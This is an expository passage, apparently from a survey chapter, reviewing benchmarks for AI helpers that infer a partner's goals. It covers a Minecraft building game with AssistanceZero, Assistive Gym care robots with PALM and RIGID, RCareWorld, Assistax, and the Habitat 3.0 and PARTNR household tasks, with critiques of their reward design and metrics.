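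The score uses the edit distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid $s$ into the plan $\theta$. If the players' actions change the grid from $s$ to $s'$, the reward is

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

The paper prints the two terms in the reverse order, which would reward mistakes. A correct block brings the grid one action closer to the plan and earns 1 point. A block placed where the plan has air loses 1 point because somebody will have to break it, and breaking it earns the point back. By the same logic, stone in a cell meant for glass should lose 1 point, since the distance rises from one action to two, but an appendix to the paper gives 0 for that case. The PyPI page for the published code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, shows data folders with "place_wrong_reward_-1" in their names, so the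 penalty is probably an adjustable setting.

The rewards over an episode add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. That total doesn't depend on who placed the blocks or when. If the partner would finish the house by herself in time, an idle helper gets the same total as a busy one. Speed matters because of the discount factor, which was 0.95 per step in training, so a block placed 14 steps later was worth about half as much.

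### How high is the wall?

Suppose that the partner is building a stone wall five blocks long. She has laid the bottom row and the first block of the second. Judging by the houses it trained on, the helper gives a 20% chance that the wall is two blocks high, 50% that it is three and 30% that it is four. (These numbers are invented.)

If a block has a probability $p$ of being right, placing it earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so it is worth placing when $p$ is above one half:

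| Row | Chance that it belongs to the wall | Average points per block |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 100% | 1 |
| Third | 80% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 30% | −0.4 |

The helper should finish the second row. If it has to decide at once, it should then build the third row and stop. If the partner puts a block on the fourth row, the helper can fill in the other four blocks of that row. If she breaks a block in the third row, the wall is probably only two rows high, and the helper should break the rest of the third row. The points cancel out in that case, but the players have wasted ten actions, including at least one of the partner's.

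In a session that Laidlaw and colleagues recorded, the helper had built the stone walls of a house one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the helper helped her break the others.

A more cautious helper could place a single block on the third row. If its partner breaks the block, the mistake has wasted one block instead of five, and if she builds on top of it, the helper learns that its guess was right. This works only with a partner who corrects mistakes promptly. The partner in the Minecraft game can object by breaking a block, but players in the two-shape game that Lazarski and Fisac analyze can only add blocks. A helper with the wrong belief in that game can therefore finish the wrong shape whatever the person does.

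### From digging to decorating

Digging a foundation requires the least knowledge of the plan among the kinds of help that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted the game to include. In one session, the player marked out the edge of the foundation, the helper broke blocks inside the outline, and they finished it together. A roof requires more knowledge because the helper has to work out its shape. In another session, the player started the roof and then worked elsewhere while the helper continued it. Decorations require the most, because the helper can't tell from a wall that a flower pot should go beside it.

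This range gives a learning algorithm somewhere to start, because a helper that knows little can still do something useful. But too much easy help would spoil the test, as it did when fetching the plate saved nearly as many steps as fetching the right glass. In one version of the game, players have to collect blocks from a supply at the side of the grid, so a helper could be useful just by fetching them. In their experiments, the researchers instead gave both players unlimited blocks to make the helper's job harder.

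To make training practical, the researchers wrote their own simulation of Minecraft, which runs about 100 times as fast as the real game. It can also connect to Minecraft when a person wants to play. Their main helper trained for 500 rounds in 256 copies of the game, with 64 steps per copy in each round. That is about 8.2 million steps, equivalent to about 5,500 full episodes.

### Results with two simulated partners

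The first simulated partner was a network trained to imitate five people recorded in 18 games. Like the imitation models in Overcooked-AI, it played worse than the people it imitated, completing 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The second partner combined the same network with planning and completed 91%. It planned as if the helper would do nothing, so it didn't choose moves to teach the helper.

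The researchers compared PPO with their own method, AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the plan and the partner's next actions from everything that has happened so far. It uses these predictions to simulate the results of possible moves, then chooses the move that looks best.

The table gives average results on houses that the helpers had not seen before. The partner's actions include only placing and breaking blocks.

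| Simulated partner | Helper | House completed | Partner's actions | Built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | copies a builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
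| Imitation and planning | copies a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house with either partner, but more of its work replaced the partner's own when the partner was better. With the weaker partner, the helper built 27% of the house, and the partner's share fell from about 71% to 53%. So 18 of the helper's 27 percentage points replaced her work, and the other 9 were parts of the house that she wouldn't have got to. With the better partner, about 23 of the 26 points replaced her work. The share of the house completed is therefore a poor measure of help when the partner is competent. The percentage of actions she saves is a better measure, and it was 21% with the weaker partner and 27% with the better one.

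The helper that copies a builder was trained on 10,000 games played by the imitation partner, with the plan removed from the data. It predicts what a builder would do next and acts when its confidence is high. In the Minecraft game, it saved the partner only 5 of her 245 actions. Its approach resembles the method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, in which the assistant writes the longest piece of code that is predictable enough according to a language model.

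One likely reason is that a builder's next move can be hard to predict even when the plan is obvious. If a row lacks five blocks, the builder might place any of them next. A helper that waits until it can confidently predict her next move will wait a long time, although it could safely place all five. The helper trained to imitate a human expert assistant did hardly any better. It was trained on only nine of that expert's games, so its result is weak evidence against imitating good helpers in general.

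The researchers also trained eight helpers, each with a different simulated partner, and tested every helper with all eight partners. Helpers trained with partners that built as efficiently as possible did worst, and those trained with partners that combined imitation with planning did best. Efficient partners are poor predictors of what people do, so a helper trained only with them will misinterpret an ordinary person's moves.

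### Why PPO learned to do nothing

PPO learned to avoid building because most of its early attempts lost points. It starts by acting more or less at random, and even in a cell that should hold a block, a randomly chosen block type is right only about one time in ten. An idle helper loses no points and, because the reward is shared, still gains a point for every correct block its partner places.

Good actions are also hard to recognise. In the wall example, placing a block on the third row is sensible but loses a point one time in five. The partner's successes and mistakes change the reward at the same time, and their effects add up over hundreds of steps. PPO has to use this noisy signal to learn simultaneously how to predict the plan and how to act on its predictions.

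Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make the signal clearer by rewarding the helper only for its own blocks. Without this change, the helper moved around or repeatedly placed and broke the same block. As they point out, the change also gives the helper a reason to stop its partner from building so that it can place the blocks itself. With this change, an extra reward for choosing the right type of block, and no memory, the helper built 7.2% of the house.

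That was the best of 21 variants in a longer comparison. The worst had a share of −14.4%, meaning it undid more than it built, and the pair completed only 62.4% of the house.

The researchers think AssistanceZero succeeds because it separates predicting the house plan from choosing an action. The PPO results partly support this. Some PPO variants also learned to predict the house plan but couldn't use the prediction to plan their actions, and the best variant didn't learn to predict the house plan at all. When the researchers removed AssistanceZero's memory of earlier steps, its share fell from 25.2% to −0.6%, even though it could still see the whole grid and who had last changed each cell. Seeing only the current state of the house apparently wasn't enough for it to help.

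### No run with a helper that knows the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tested agents that knew the plan, but only when they built alone. PPO completed 79% of a house in three minutes and 99% in ten, while people completed 25% and 80%. So PPO's difficulty as a helper doesn't come from the building itself. A helper that knew the plan and built at that speed would leave its partner little to do, which suggests that AssistanceZero's 27% is well below the best possible result.

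We can't say how far below, because the comparison didn't include an oracle helper. Adding one would not have been hard, since the helper's network already has an input for the plan, which the researchers leave empty when the plan is hidden. The published code also has a switch that controls which players in Minecraft see the blueprint.

There was also no run with a goal-blind helper, which could place in each cell whatever block most of the training houses have there. By the $2p - 1$ rule, this earns points only in cells where the same block is right more than half the time. PPO could in principle have found those cells without watching its partner. Its failure to do so suggests that there are few of them, but this is weak evidence because PPO failed at so much else. Without these two runs, we can't calculate how much of the goal gap AssistanceZero closes.

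### A silent partner with a finished blueprint

The partner's plan is complete before she places the first block, and it never changes. People who play the partner see the house as a transparent blueprint and fill it in. The CraftAssist players who first built these houses could decide what to build as they went along, but the game treats each finished house as what the partner wanted from the start. If she breaks a block, the helper can therefore only infer that its guess was wrong, not that she changed her mind.

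*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection to assistance games. These games let the helper be unsure which utility function a person has, but they assume she has one. The paper draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values can't be measured on a common scale. The objection matters little for a game about copying a blueprint, where the plan already exists. It matters more for helping someone design a house, because she may want both light and privacy without a settled view of how much of one she would give up for the other.

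The lack of speech makes some easy problems hard. In the wall example, the helper's best guess earns 3 points on average from the third and fourth rows. If the helper could ask how high the wall should be, the partner would only have to say a number, and the helper would earn 5.5. It could also use the answer for the other three walls.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version of the game for chatbots, where messages are the actions and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar game. The assistant can ask questions or act, and the user can set penalties for reading a question, writing an answer or getting the wrong help. The assistant's model of the user also differs from the program that plays the user in the tests. This makes the tests harder and more realistic than the one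 behind AssistanceZero's results in the table, where the helper was tested with the same simulated partner it had trained with.

Every block in the Minecraft game counts equally, so a floor of 50 blocks counts ten times as much as five windows, even though the floor is much easier to guess and the partner may care more about the windows. The researchers report the helper's contribution as a single percentage, and that contribution could be mostly floors and foundations. Separate figures for foundations, walls, roofs and decorations would show how much of the help depended on knowing this particular house.

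The main project to build on the game so far is a public demonstration by the company Gensyn. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant starts out knowing little more than the game's commands. After a player completes an episode, the software uses the recording to train an updated assistant. The announcement includes no measurements of how much the assistant helps. In Gensyn's documentation for the code, *BlockAssist*, players build from a changing selection of prepared structures, such as cottages, towers and domes. An assistant that keeps training on the same few structures could learn to recognise them, which is much easier than working out the plan of a house it has never seen.

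## Assistive Gym and simulated physical care

Researchers train robots for physical care in simulation, where mistakes injure nobody. A real robot that presses too hard on someone's arm hurts that person, and neither of them can undo the harm, whereas a partner in Minecraft can break a block that a helper has misplaced.

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used simulator in which a robot helps someone who has trouble moving with tasks such as scratching an itch, eating and getting dressed. The scratching task can test goal inference if only the person knows where she itches. The original robots almost certainly received the location, and only later researchers hid it.

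### The body and the robots

Assistive Gym runs on PyBullet, a physics engine that calculates how objects move, collide and press on each other. Researchers can choose among four commercial robots: the PR2, Baxter, Sawyer and Jaco. The Jaco is a single arm that can be mounted on a wheelchair.

The simulated person has 40 joints and the measurements of an average man or woman. Each new person gets one of three limitations at random: a tremor that shakes the arm or head by up to 20 degrees, joints with as little as a quarter of their normal strength, or joints that move through as little as half of their normal range.

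How far one joint can turn depends on the position of the others, so fixed limits for each joint would allow some painful or impossible poses. A neural network trained on recordings of people's movements checks the simulated person's arms at every step. If a pose is impossible, the simulator returns the arm to its last possible pose.

### One scratch, from observation to reward

In the scratching task, the robot holds a small tool and the itch is at a random point on the person's right arm. An episode lasts 20 seconds, with ten steps per second. At each step, the robot receives the position and orientation of its tool, the angles of its own joints, the force on the tool, and the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist. A small neural network turns these numbers into a change of angle for each of the seven joints in the robot's arm. The physics engine then moves the robot's arm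 and calculates what it touches and how hard.

The reward for the new state $s$ has two parts:

$$r(s) = r_R(s) + r_H(s), \qquad r_H(s) = -\sum_i \alpha_i\, \omega_i\, C_i(s)$$

The task reward $r_R$ increases as the tool gets closer to the itch and when the tool makes small scratching movements there with less than 10 newtons of force (about the weight of a litre of water). The preference reward $r_H$ subtracts points for things a patient would dislike. Each $C_i$ is a penalty with weight $\omega_i$, and $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the penalty applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't.

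| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| moving the tool fast | 0.25 |
| pressing on the body away from the target | 0.01 |
| pressing near the target with more than 10 newtons | 0.05 |
| spilling food or water on the person | 1 |
| food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
| clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| high pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The weights aren't directly comparable, because the penalties have different units. The speed penalty adds the speeds of the robot's two tools in metres per second, and counts a single arm twice. A one-armed robot that moves its tool at 0.2 metres per second loses $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ points per step, or 20 points over an episode. This is small compared with the 281 points the Jaco averaged in this task with a person who held still.

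### A visible target and fixed preferences

Erickson and colleagues don't mention the itch in their paper's list of observations. The best evidence that the robot observed its location comes from *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, by He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022). They first adapted the bathing task in its original form, in which both the robot and the person observe the place to wash. They then made a new task by removing this information from the robot's input.

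The original results also suggest that the robot had access to the itch's location. If the person holds still, nothing on the published list of the robot's inputs indicates where she itches, yet the best robot scratched the right spot in 54% of trials.

Hiding the target would make little difference in most of the other tasks. Food and water always go to the mouth, the washcloth has to cover the whole arm, and the sleeve always goes up the same arm. Scratching is the only one of the six tasks where the robot might not be able to work out from the person's pose where she wants it to go.

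Which of the simulated patient's preferences count depends on the task, but their weights are the same for every patient, so the robot doesn't have to infer what she wants or how she likes it done. Her physical limitation does vary, and the robot isn't told what it is. But it sees where her arm is at every step, so it can often respond to her movements without identifying their cause.

### Training the person along with the robot

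Erickson and colleagues used PPO to train a separate policy for every combination of robot and task. They trained each policy three times, kept the best version and tested it in 100 trials. At first, the simulated person tried to hold still. The researchers then gave her a learned policy that moved her arm or head, and trained it together with the robot's policy using a shared reward.

The table gives the success rate of whichever robot had the highest average reward:

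| Task | Person holds still | Person trained with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch an itch | 54% | 68% |
| Wash an arm in bed | 24% | 81% |
| Feed from a spoon | 88% | 99% |
| Give a drink from a cup | 72% | 79% |
| Pull on the sleeve of a hospital gown | 26% | 89% |
| Lift an arm back onto the bed | 8% | – |

Across the five tasks tested both ways, the average rose from 52.8% to 83.2%. Washing and dressing account for most of the gain. An active person can turn her arm so that the robot can reach the underside, or move her arm toward the sleeve. Some robots did worse, however; Baxter's average reward for scratching fell from 225 to 83.

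These success rates measure the robot and the person together, so some of the improvement may be the person's own work. The researchers left out the last task because an active person could often lift her arm back onto the bed herself. In a 2022 study that trained simulated people in a similar way, He and colleagues found that a person with no penalty for effort was more likely to scratch her own itch. A run with an active person and an idle robot would have shown how much she could do alone.

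Joint training also produces habits that only the two trained agents share. Suppose that early in training, by chance, the person turns her forearm outwards and the robot scratches the right spot. Both earn points, so she turns her forearm more often and the robot learns to reach where it will be. In another training run, she might raise her elbow instead. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) shows four pairs whose training differed only in the random seed, and the people move differently in each.

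A real patient can't know which movement the robot relies on, and may be unable to make it. Agents trained by self-play in Overcooked also relied on movements that new partners didn't know to make, but collisions in the game only wasted time.

### Hiding the itch

In the 2022 study, He and colleagues hid the itch's location from the robot. They divided the possible locations into four equal parts, trained the robot with people whose itches were in three of them, and tested it with people whose itches were in the fourth.

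The simulated people trained jointly with robots that could see where the itch was, so they had no need to signal its location. They did learn to move in ways that made the itch easier to reach. A robot that can't see the itch can use these movements as evidence of where it is, as helpers in the simulated homes do with a partner's actions.

Their method, called PALM, has a network that summarises the last four steps in a few numbers $z$. A second network uses $z$ to predict how the person will move next. Training reduces

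$$\lVert D(z) - a^H_{t+1} \rVert^2 + c\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}\big)$$

where $D(z)$ is the predicted movement and $a^H_{t+1}$ is the actual one. The last term keeps the distribution $q(z)$ of the summaries close to a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$, which encourages similar people to get similar summaries. The robot chooses its action from $z$ and its current observation. During training, it also learns to imitate a robot that can see the itch.

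The researchers compared PALM with several other methods, including an ordinary recurrent network, which has a memory but no separate summary of the person. The table gives rewards as a fraction of what a robot that knows the target earns:

| Simulated people | PALM, familiar places | Recurrent network, familiar places | PALM, new places | Recurrent network, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
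| Itches anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, and people who differ in how much they move | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

PALM did better with every group of new people, but it still earned only half of the possible reward with the easier groups and a quarter with the hardest. Varying how much people move makes the problem much harder, even when the itches are in familiar places.

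He et al. attribute PALM's advantage to its prediction of people's movements, but their tests with parts removed only weakly support this in the scratching task. Without the prediction, PALM scored 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25 in the new places, about the same as the 0.48, 0.49 and 0.26 it scored with it. Most of its lead over the recurrent network in the first group must come from something else, perhaps because PALM's policy receives the current observation directly as well as the summary.

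Prediction has a practical advantage, though, because the robot can keep learning from a new person's movements without receiving a reward, which nobody could provide in a real home. After 25 practice episodes with each new person, the scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03.

The comparison includes an oracle but no goal-blind robot, such as one that always scratches where the most people itch. The bathing task shows why that omission matters. The person wanted the robot to wash a ten-centimetre patch of her forearm, and only she knew where it was. PALM's lead was smaller than in the scratching task. He and colleagues think this is because, if the person has learned to move the patch under the cloth, a robot can do well just by keeping the cloth on her forearm, without working out where the patch is.

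### Ordinary movements that make a robot fail

The new people in those tests had unfamiliar itches, but they were still trying to help. In the 2023 study, He and colleagues searched for people whose movements look ordinary and yet make the robot fail. They first trained a robot with PPO until it scratched a particular simulated person's itch almost every time. The itch was in the middle of her forearm or the middle of her upper arm, and only she knew which. They then froze the robot and trained a new policy $\pi'_H$ for the person, to maximise

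$$-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H)$$

The first term rewards her for lowering the robot's reward $R$. The second penalises her for moving differently from the original person $\pi_H$, as judged by a network trained to tell the two apart. If $\lambda$ is zero, she can move in any way that makes the robot fail, and if it is very large, she moves almost exactly like the original person. The method, called RIGID, tries many values in between, which took 54 training runs for each robot.

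Each run gives a point on a graph, with how natural her movements are on one axis and how much they reduce the robot's reward on the other. The worst cases at each level of naturalness form a frontier. The area under the frontier measures how fragile the robot is, so a smaller area is better. An ideal robot would fail only when the person moved very strangely.

RIGID found many failures by robots trained with PPO when the person's movements scored between 0.4 and 0.8 for naturalness. A score of 1 means that the network can't distinguish the movements from the original person's. In some failures, the robot hit the person's head.

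He and colleagues compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success with the original person |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.630 | 100% |
| PPO with three different people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| PPO, then further training on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

According to the paper, the earlier methods for making robots more robust improved on PPO, but PALM did slightly worse than PPO, as its larger area shows. Being able to adapt to new itches evidently doesn't protect a robot from unexpected movements. The difference between PALM and PPO may not mean much, however, because two PPO robots that differed only in their random seed also had different frontiers. The result in the last row is more encouraging, because the robot became less fragile without doing worse with the original person.

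The researchers used a virtual-reality version of Assistive Gym to check whether RIGID had missed anything. Eight newcomers let the robot scratch them, and one of the researchers tried to make it fail. None of them did more harm than RIGID's simulated people did with equally natural movements. The researcher found one robot easier to make fail than the other, because extending an arm was enough to set it spinning. That robot also had the larger area under its frontier.

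"Natural" has a narrow meaning here, because the network learned it from 40 episodes with one simulated person, about ten minutes in all. Fifteen people who watched recordings broadly agreed with its ratings, but they were judging how closely a movement resembled that simulated person's. A patient with a tremor or a muscle spasm could get a low rating for movements that are normal for her. The low-rated part of the graph may therefore look safe to ignore even though it includes the patients who most need a careful robot.

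### More realistic patients

For *RCareWorld*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022) worked with occupational therapists, caregivers and people receiving care to make the simulated patients and their homes more realistic. They modelled six patients from clinical data, with conditions including a stroke, cerebral palsy and spinal cord injuries at three levels of the spine. For each joint, the data include separate ranges for how far the patient can move it alone and how far a caregiver can move it. The simulator can also model muscles, or soft skin and flesh that give way when the robot presses on them. Simulating soft tissue cuts the speed from 507 frames per second to 87.

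The 16 houses come in three levels of accessibility, with equipment such as lifts and hospital beds. The tasks are feeding, bathing, dressing, moving a limb, opening doors and lifting a toilet lid. Robots trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 92% of trials at feeding, 99% at bathing, 93% at dressing, 83% at lifting the lid and 65% at moving a limb.

High success rates at these tasks don't show that a robot can work out what a patient wants. Each of the four tasks that involve touching a patient always has the same patient. In the bathing task, this is Natalia, who has a spinal cord injury, and the robot succeeds if it wipes down to her elbow without pressing too hard. The position of her elbow varies slightly each time, but the goal never changes.

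Ye and colleagues also tried the bathing policy on a real person of similar build, and it succeeded in four of five attempts. Markers on the person's shoulder and elbow showed the robot where to start and finish. The person was comfortable with forces of up to 20 newtons, so the researchers entered that range before training. Assistive Gym starts penalising force near the target at 10 newtons, which suggests that one standard setting can fit an individual badly.

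### Partners with different preferences

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) gives up some realism for speed. It uses simple rigid shapes and no cloth, so it can't simulate dressing, but a training run takes about 20 minutes, compared with about eight hours in Assistive Gym. Its five tasks are scratching, bathing, feeding, brushing teeth and moving a weak arm.

Speed makes it practical to train many partners, and the researchers trained 630 for each task. The partners differ in their disabilities and in how fast the robot should move, how hard it should press, and how much they mind being touched repeatedly. For speed and force, the robot earns the full preference reward while it stays within the partner's range. Outside the range, the reward for a value $x$ is the fraction

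$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is the middle of the range and $w$ is half its width. With the default speed range of 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second, a robot moving at 0.18 gets about 14% of the reward for speed. The formula also has a sudden step in it, because the fraction drops from 100% to 61% as soon as the robot leaves the range.

In a deliberately hard test, a robot trained with the five partners who cared most about speed, then worked with the other 625. It earned clearly less reward with the new partners, and nearly all of the drop was in the preference part of the reward. The gap was much smaller when the robot trained with more partners, or with partners picked at random.

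The robot receives each partner's preferences as seven numbers, along with the distance and direction to the target, so its failure was not in working out what people like. It had practised with only five similar people and had not learned how to act on the new partners' preferences. Removing the seven numbers from its input would make Assistax a test of inference, provided that the partners' movements reveal what they like.

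There is also direct evidence that a robot and its training partner can develop private conventions. Hinckeldey and colleagues took 32 trained pairs for each task and tested every robot with every partner. Many combinations worked, but in the scratching task, one robot and its partner did well only with each other.

### When the partner can't show what she wants

Someone who needs a robot to scratch her arm usually can't reach the spot, so she can't show the robot what she wants by doing it herself. In the simulated homes and the Minecraft game, by contrast, the partner can do the task herself, and the helper can infer what to do next from her progress. In physical care, the disability that makes help necessary may also remove the best evidence about the goal. Real patients can often say "lower", but some can't speak, and the simulated people in Assistive Gym and Assistax can only move.

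Touch can provide some of the missing evidence. In a simple two-dimensional task that He and colleagues built to show this, a robot has to move a person to a place that only she knows. She gives no clue until the robot touches her, then pushes back at a right angle to the direction she wants to go. The robot has to learn what the push means. PALM earned 72% of the oracle's reward when her target lay in a familiar direction and 38% when it didn't.

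A robot that runs its tool along someone's arm to find an itch may annoy or hurt her, so searching by touch is riskier than opening a cupboard to see what is inside. The robot should therefore be more certain before it touches her than it would need to be before fetching a plate, and it should be gentle while it is still unsure.

Comfort is hard to infer in these simulators because discomfort often has no visible effect. Assistive Gym calculates how much the passive person dislikes a touch and subtracts that penalty from the robot's reward, but the person doesn't wince or pull away. The robot can learn from the penalty during training to be gentler with everyone, but afterward it can't tell when a particular person would like a lighter touch.

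Penalizing discomfort in the reward also lets a robot trade comfort against progress. If the penalty's weight is low enough, a robot could earn more by finishing the job roughly than by stopping. Penalties can also outweigh progress. In Assistive Gym's arm-lifting task, the robots often lifted with the thin edge of the tool, and the penalties for pressure left all four with negative average rewards. Ye and colleagues are stricter about safety when they score bathing. They count a trial as a failure if the robot exceeds the force limit, however well it washes the arm.

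## Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR

Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR return to household chores. A robot and a simulated person both walk around a whole house, whereas the robots in Assistive Gym work within arm's reach of someone who can barely move. PARTNR has 60 houses, compared with seven apartments in Watch-And-Help, and its tasks are written as ordinary sentences, such as a request to wash the dishes and put them on the shelves. In both environments the robot knows the task from the start, so they test whether it can share the work. In PARTNR's main experiment, two agents took longer than one.

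### The simulator

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator with a robot and simulated people, called humanoids. The robot is a model of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics machine with one arm. The humanoids come in 12 body shapes. Each has a jointed skeleton, which the simulator uses to detect collisions, and a skin that appears in the robot's camera images. They walk by repeating a recorded stride and reach for things by moving between stored poses.

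Storing the poses in advance makes the simulation fast. With 16 copies running on one graphics processor, it produces about 1,190 frames per second. The robots trained for 100 million steps or more, which would have been impractical on a much slower simulator. Training used 37 houses, and the researchers kept another 12 for validation and 10 for testing.

### Finding and following a person

In social navigation, the first of the simulator's two tasks, a person walks between random points in the house. The robot's only goal, which never changes, is to find her and then stay one to two metres away, facing her. The robot has a depth camera on its arm and a detector that reports whether a person is in view. It also always receives her distance and direction, even through walls, but it has no map.

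An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps and ends early if the robot bumps into her. Finding counts as a success if the robot gets within range and faces her before time runs out. The measure of how efficiently it does so is

$$\text{SPS} = S \cdot \frac{l}{\max(l, p)}$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $p$ is the number of steps the robot took, and $l$ is the smallest number it could have taken if it had known her whole route in advance. The following rate is

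$$F = \frac{w}{\max(E - l, w)}$$

where $w$ is the number of steps the robot spends following her properly and $E$ is the maximum length of the episode. If the robot could have reached her after 200 steps and follows her for 650 of the remaining 1,300, its following rate is 0.5. An early collision lowers this rate too, because the formula still counts the steps that the collision cut off.

| Robot | Found her | Finding efficiency | Following rate | Episodes with a collision |
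|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a map | 100% | 0.97 | 0.51 | 52% |
| Trained robot | 97% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 51% |
| Trained without her location | 76% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 48% |
| Trained without the depth camera | 94% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 71% |

The trained robot learned to back away in narrow spaces to make room for the simulated person. It still collided with her in about half of the episodes, a high rate for a task that requires keeping a safe distance.

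The robot can find and follow her more easily if it anticipates where she is going, but it does nothing to help her get there. Puig and colleagues say that its objective is independent of hers. The task tests whether the robot can move safely around people, which a household helper must be able to do, but it doesn't test whether the robot can help them.

### Moving two objects

In the other task, social rearrangement, the robot and the person work together to move two objects from one place in the house to another. The robot gets the three-dimensional coordinates of each object's starting point and destination, so it knows the entire goal. It sees through a depth camera, senses its own movements and receives the person's distance and direction. It isn't told what the person is doing or which object she means to take.

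An episode succeeds if both objects reach their destinations in time. Relative efficiency compares the number of steps the person needs alone with the number the pair needs:

$$\text{RE} = \frac{L_{\text{alone}}}{L_{\text{together}}}$$

If the pair takes half as long, relative efficiency is 200%, which is the same as a speedup of 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the larger of $L_{\text{together}}$ and the maximum episode length. That would always be the maximum length, and it contradicts the paper's own example of 200%.)

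The researchers trained robots with different sets of partners. Some partners were neural networks that learned alongside the robot, while others followed a fixed plan, such as always moving the same object. They then tested every robot with the same ten partners. Each robot had typically trained with about a third of them.

| Training partners | Success with training partners | Success with the ten test partners | Efficiency with training partners | Efficiency with the ten test partners |
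|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that learns | 98.5% | 50.9% | 159% | 106% |
| Eight that learn | 92.2% | 48.5% | 135% | 100% |
| One planner, always the same object | 91.2% | 50.4% | 152% | 110% |
| Two planners, one for each object | 66.9% | 70.2% | 110% | 102% |
| Those two and one that moves both | 77.8% | 71.8% | 119% | 102% |
| Those three and one that stands still | 72.4% | 71.3% | 105% | 104% |

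The averages near 50% combine very different results with different partners. A robot trained with a single partner learns to fetch one particular object and leave the other to its partner. The pair does very well if a new partner prefers the other object, but if both go for the same one, the remaining object may stay where it is until time runs out. The robot trained with one fixed planner succeeded almost always with some test partners and almost never with others. Training with eight learning partners didn't prevent this, because those partners turned out fairly similar.

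Robots trained with a mixture of planners were more reliable, but they barely saved their partners any time. A relative efficiency of 102% means that the partner finishes about 2% sooner than she would alone. (Real people, who changed their own plans to suit the robot, gained more from its help.)

These are failures of coordination, like the collisions in Overcooked-AI's narrow ring. The robot has the correct location for every object and only has to detect which object is left. It seems to have learned little from tracking its partner. When the researchers retrained the robot from the fifth row without its partner's distance and direction, success with the test partners fell only from 71.8% to 68.7%.

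When the researchers removed the same robot's basic movements, such as stepping backwards, its success rate with its training partners rose from 77.8% to 85.7% because it no longer spent time getting out of their way. But collisions rose from 12% of episodes to 32%, so a comparison of only success and speed would favor the robot that collides more often.

### PARTNR's instructions

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, used this simulator for a much larger set of tasks. PARTNR has 100,000 training tasks and two sets of 1,000 for validation and testing, spread over 60 houses with 5,819 different objects. Each task is an instruction in English. There are four types, though one instruction can combine several of the last three:

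| Type | Example | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint-free | Move all the dirty plates to the sink | either agent can do any part, so they have to divide the work |
| Spatial | Put the books next to each other on the shelf | objects must end up in the right arrangement |
| Temporal | Take the candles off the dining table, then bring the plates | the order matters |
| Heterogeneous | Wash the dishes before putting them on the shelves | the robot can carry dishes but can't wash them |

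Both agents can walk, search rooms, carry objects, and open and close furniture. Only the simulated human can clean, fill, pour, or switch things on and off.

Writing so many tasks by hand would have taken too long, so Chang and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, write most of them. They gave it a list of the rooms, furniture and objects in a house, and it proposed instructions and where everything should be at the start. The researchers loaded each proposal into the simulator and threw out impossible ones, such as clearing a living room in a house without one, or folding clothes, which the simulator doesn't support.

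The surviving instructions were repetitive, and many were about dishes and kitchens. People rewrote them for variety, producing 1,000 checked tasks. In all, the researchers discarded or edited about 90% of what the model had written freely. They then gave the model one checked task at a time to adapt to another house, for example by replacing dishes in the living room with toys in the bedroom. They removed or edited about 10% of these adaptations.

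### A program that checks the result

Each task also needs a program that decides whether the agents have done it. Suppose that the instruction is to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. The program contains three conditions, which the paper calls propositions:

1. Two cups are in the kitchen.
2. Two cups are full.
3. Two cups are on the dining table.

It also contains rules for how the agents must meet these conditions. The same two cups must satisfy all three conditions. Otherwise, the agents could pass by filling two cups and putting two empty ones on the table. The first condition only has to be true at some point during the task, but the other two must still be true at the end. In tasks with a required order, meeting the conditions out of order counts as failure.

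The program reads the whole sequence of events and calculates the share of conditions met. If the cups reach the table empty, the task is two thirds complete. The task counts as a success only if all the conditions are met. Neither measure depends on which agent did the work or how long it took, so the researchers count simulation steps separately to measure time.

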